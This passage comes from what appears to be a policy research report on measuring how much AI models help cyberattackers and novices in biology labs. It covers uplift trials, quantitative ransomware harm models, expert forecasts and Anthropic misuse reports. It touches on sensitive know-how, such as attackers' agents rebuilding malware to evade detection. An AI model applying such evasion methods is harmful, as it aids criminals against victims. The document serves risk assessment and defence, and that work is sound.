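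Each task starts with the earlier steps of the attack already done, so researchers can measure help with later steps even when an early failure would otherwise have ended the attempt. The tasks must also be hard enough to reveal differences between conditions. Sperisen and colleagues warn that current agents may soon solve nearly all undefended challenges, and B, C and D would then all score close to 100%. The monitoring system makes the tasks harder and penalizes reckless actions. The penalty matters because 15 of the 20 people with AI in the experiment by Yu and colleagues tested systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without it. The researchers should pilot the tasks and keep those on which both people and agents sometimes succeed.

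The 12 tasks take each person 18 hours, or three six-hour days. If all 150 people take part within three weeks, the companies need to keep their models fixed only for that period. At $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second experiment, paying the participants would cost $135,000. Building the networks would probably cost more than that, which is a reason to share them. Paskov and colleagues report that interviewees expected large savings from a common library of tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes register such trials in advance in a secure archive, where independent reviewers could check the methods without making sensitive details public.

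Once the networks exist, the trial can continue with new participants as companies release new models, an option Righetti also raises for METR. The researchers would replace the downloadable model in condition B whenever a better one appeared. They would keep condition A and a few secret tasks the same from year to year so that they could also measure how much attackers' abilities had risen in total.

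## From measured uplift to a change in risk

An uplift trial estimates how much a model changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. A government planning its defences needs to know how much harm attacks will do in a year, which depends on three other factors as well:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

In a trial, the researchers decide how many people take part and how often they try, and breaking into a practice network harms nobody. Outside the trial, doubling the probability of success doubles the harm only if the model doesn't change the number of attackers, how often they try, or how much harm each success causes.

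Suppose 100 criminals each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of harm. A new model raises their success rate to 6%. It also attracts 200 people with less skill, who each attempt ten attacks a year and succeed 3% of the time.

| | Attackers | Success rate | Successful attacks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 100 | 5% | 50 | $5m |
| Existing attackers use the model | 100 | 6% | 60 | $6m |
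| Newcomers join them | 300 | 4% | 120 | $12m |

In a trial with the original criminals, the risk ratio would be 1.2, but total harm rises by a factor of 2.4, mostly because more people attempt attacks. The success rate across all attacks falls from 5% to 4%, so someone who looked only at that rate would think the model had made attackers less capable.

The success ratio can also exaggerate the change in harm. A gang that already has as many victims as it can negotiate with may respond to a higher success rate by attacking fewer companies. Attackers may also ignore a method that works. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make an AI system misread it. A landmark paper on them appeared in 2013 and thousands more followed, but there is a striking lack of documented cases in which criminals used the technique to harm a live system. Lukošiūtė and Swanda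 expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise and does not make detection more likely. Of these conditions, uplift trials best measure whether the tool needs little expertise.

### Putting numbers on the four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated all four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Their most detailed example is a gang of about ten people that attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, encrypting files and threatening to publish stolen data. Without AI, the estimate is:

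10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of passing each step in the attack chain. The harm per successful attack is $650,000 in recovery costs plus an average of $165,000 in ransom (about 30% of victims pay, at around $550,000 each). Most of this harm is money that the gang never receives, so criminals' income is a poor measure of the damage they do.

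Income is still useful for checking the estimate. These figures imply that each gang takes about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. The team thinks roughly 3,000 people do this work, which would bring the total to about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The baseline is therefore plausible as a whole, although errors in the separate factors could be cancelling each other out.

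To estimate the effect of AI, the team linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, following a method that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in full. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts imagined an AI model that could solve a particular challenge and all the easier ones, then estimated, for example, how many gangs would attack small companies if they had it. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

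Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only the ransomware attack on small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

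A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from the ranges that expert had given, and multiplied them. It did this 100,000 times. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' answers produced these results:

| | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs, with the AI of October 2025 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Attacks per gang per year, with the same AI | 215 | 71 to 588 |
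| Total harm per year, with the same AI | $103m | $9m to $1,750m |
| Total harm per year, with AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $196m | $30m to $2,910m |

In the third row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, while moving from the weaker AI to the stronger one does not quite double the most likely value. The human experts were less certain than the simulated ones, so their range would probably be even wider. Murray and colleagues also found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even after a perfect trial of attackers' success rates.

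Total harm rose in seven of the nine cases. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The fall is also partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed the rare, very high values and so lowered the average.

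The benchmarks are also weak evidence about some of the factors. For example, solving cryptography puzzles has little to do with whether a victim pays a ransom. The human experts noted that the hardest part of joining an established ransomware operation isn't technical, and that one such operation, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The estimates also compare attackers with no useful AI to attackers with full access to a model's dangerous abilities, so they reflect AI's total contribution, not the marginal uplift from one release.

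Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see which estimate they disagree with, which is impossible when a company calls a risk "moderate". For now, though, the method is more useful for finding gaps in knowledge than for helping a regulator decide whether to allow a release.

### Finding the phases where AI cuts costs

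The bottleneck tests that Rodriguez and colleagues built at Google DeepMind do not require an estimate of the number of attackers. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

Analysts consider how much time, labour and knowledge a phase of an attack requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They test how fast and how reliably a model, or a person using it, completes the phase. They also use how detailed the prompts have to be as a rough estimate of how much knowledge the attacker still needs. They then combine the savings into a single "cost differential score".

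In 2025, DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weak model by current standards, on its 50 challenges, and the model solved 12. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Defenders can use such results to decide which phase of an attack to make harder.

The combined score needs careful weighting. Suppose an attacker spends $9,000 finding an unknown software flaw and $1,000 writing convincing emails. One AI tool cuts the cost of the emails by 90%, and another cuts the cost of finding the flaw by 50%. If both phases count equally, the email tool looks better, with an average saving of 45% against 25%. But it saves the attacker only $900, while the other saves $4,500. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest weighting by how common or critical each attack or phase is, which solves this problem only if the critical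 phases are also the expensive ones.

Cheaper attacks can make new victims profitable, but predicting how many more attacks will follow requires knowing how many such victims exist and whether the cost of an attack had protected them.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Because experts have to supply so many of these numbers, it matters how good their judgement is. The Active Site trial, in which access to models did not clearly help novices in the laboratory, provided a rare test. While it was still running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers:

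| | Internet only | With models | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' estimates of the success rates were the furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But their two median estimates imply the smallest uplift, which is the closest to the actual ratio. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

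The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people in the group with models would finish. Only four of the 77 did, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%, less than half the forecast. The evidence against their other predictions is weaker. The result for the internet group is compatible with the forecast of 12%. A risk ratio of 2.3 is also compatible with the trial, whose interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

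The institute also asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak, including an accidental leak, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasters then imagined a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

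A forecast that risk will rise less than skill makes sense if novices cause only part of the risk. If they account for a quarter of it and become five times as likely to succeed, total risk doubles (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may have had other reasons. Some may have doubted that success in the laboratory would lead to an attack, while others may have taken it as a sign that models would help trained biologists too.

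Few respondents changed their estimates much after seeing the actual results. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

An earlier survey shows that experts are most likely to go wrong when they infer risk from a model's test results. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By early 2025, according to Luca Righetti's essay for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of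 virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices with o3 and similar models did no better on the trial's main outcome.

The weak point is inferring what people can do with a model from its test scores. The cyber estimates by Murray and colleagues also depend on this inference, and nobody has yet checked the expert answers behind them against a trial. It would be better to have experts predict the results of many trials and give more weight to those who do well. Lowering all such estimates would be a mistake because, as Parry and colleagues note, benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. The next test could be a repeat of the Active Site trial, for which the forecasters expect 7% of people with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

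### What misuse reports can add

Records of real attacks avoid the problem of volunteers standing in for criminals. AI developers can see some of what malicious users ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over the course of a year. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

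This rise is hard to interpret without knowing how many attackers of each kind there were. The 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught, investigated and could describe in enough detail. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers in the first half, the higher-risk share would be 33%. If better detection let it catch 250 higher-risk attackers in the second half, and it still caught 200 low-risk ones, the share would be 56%, even though the attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also saw more requests for help with working inside networks that attackers had already entered.

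The risk score used by Guru and colleagues cannot supply the missing information. It adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without a known victim. The score is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but Guru and colleagues state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

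Anthropic's case studies, several of which it published in 2025, give more detail about fewer attackers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". That is the right quantity to measure, but Anthropic had no comparison group with which to measure it. In one case, criminals took about 34 hours to steal login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Calculating the uplift would require knowing how long the same people would have taken with their old tools. Anthropic suspects they belonged to ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts, so they might have succeeded anyway, only more slowly.

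Attribution is uncertain too. Anthropic describes these criminals as suspected affiliates, and it links a Russian-speaking espionage group to a known state operation because its own evidence is consistent with public reporting. Mistaken attribution distorts the number of attackers, since one person with five accounts can look like five people. In one case, attackers spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim, so their activity appeared under the victim's account. Investigators used to judge who was behind an attack partly by its sophistication, but Anthropic no longer considers that a reliable sign. If that is right, attackers become harder to count as AI helps them more.

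Security firms see victims and damage, but they often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI, and they miss attacks that nobody detects or reports. They also disagree on basic figures. Murray and colleagues cite two firms that put the share of ransomware victims who pay at about 30%, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggests at least 56%, possibly because Sophos asked companies about their worst attack. To estimate success rates with and without AI, researchers would need to link AI developers' records of requests to security firms' records of what happened next.

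Misuse reports are strongest as proof that something is possible. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that agents cannot carry out most of a real intrusion. Researchers can also use the reports to choose tasks for trials. But a collection of notable cases, which Anthropic itself calls atypical, cannot show how often attacks succeed or how many would have happened without AI.

### Comparing places and dates

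Researchers could study real attacks the way economists studied the customer-support assistant, by comparing changes over time in places that get a model earlier with changes in places that get it later. Suppose a company releases a model in one region six months before another. In those six months, attacks launched from the first region rise from 100 to 132 a month, and those from the second rise from 100 to 110. If attacks from the first region would also have risen to 110 without the model, early access increased them by 20% (132 ÷ 110). This estimate would combine the model's effects on the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate, which trials cannot do.

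Simply comparing the periods before and after a release gives much weaker evidence. For example, the shutdown of a free domain provider could have hidden any effect of ChatGPT in the phishing counts that Lukošiūtė and Swanda examined. A comparison between places would remove the effect of that shutdown only if the shutdown had affected both places equally. Ransom payments also vary greatly for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. The average in Sophos's surveys fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

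Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on AI and real attacks, and the data would be hard to get. Researchers would need:

- the attackers' location, since victims may be on another continent;
- counts of failed attempts as well as successes, from sensors that did not change during the study;
- several years of earlier data, to check that the two places had been following the same trend;
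- some measure of how many attackers got round the restriction.

The last item can change the answer considerably. If half of the attackers in the second region use a foreign connection to reach the model, attacks there rise to 121 instead of 110, and the apparent effect of access falls from 20% to 9%. Downloadable models are even harder to study because they become available everywhere on the same day.

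Unplanned outages may offer a cleaner comparison. If a popular model fails for six hours, researchers could check whether phishing emails or malicious login attempts drop during those hours and recover afterwards. Attackers cannot plan for an unexpected outage, but they can switch to another model or send emails they have already written. The study would need hourly data from security firms and exact outage times from developers. It would also miss help that attackers got before the outage, such as a tool they built with AI the month before.

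### Defenders use the same models

A study of real attacks would also capture AI's effect on defence. Security staff worked faster and more accurately with AI in several of Microsoft's trials, and new models are usually available to defenders as well as attackers. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their estimates because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their estimates may be too high if defenders catch up.

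No general rule determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them and can prepare to recover. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

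The espionage group in Anthropic's September report used agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware if they had. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing a new detection rule, but that works less well if the attackers can respond automatically.

The balance also depends on which defenders use AI. Suppose a model doubles attackers' chance of success. A company with AI tools stops 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and quicker recovery cuts the harm from the rest by 30%. Its expected harm falls to 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84 times the old level. Expected harm doubles for a company without those tools. If half of all companies have the tools and attackers target both groups equally, total expected harm rises by 42%. If attackers aim 80% of their attempts at companies without the tools, it rises by 77%.
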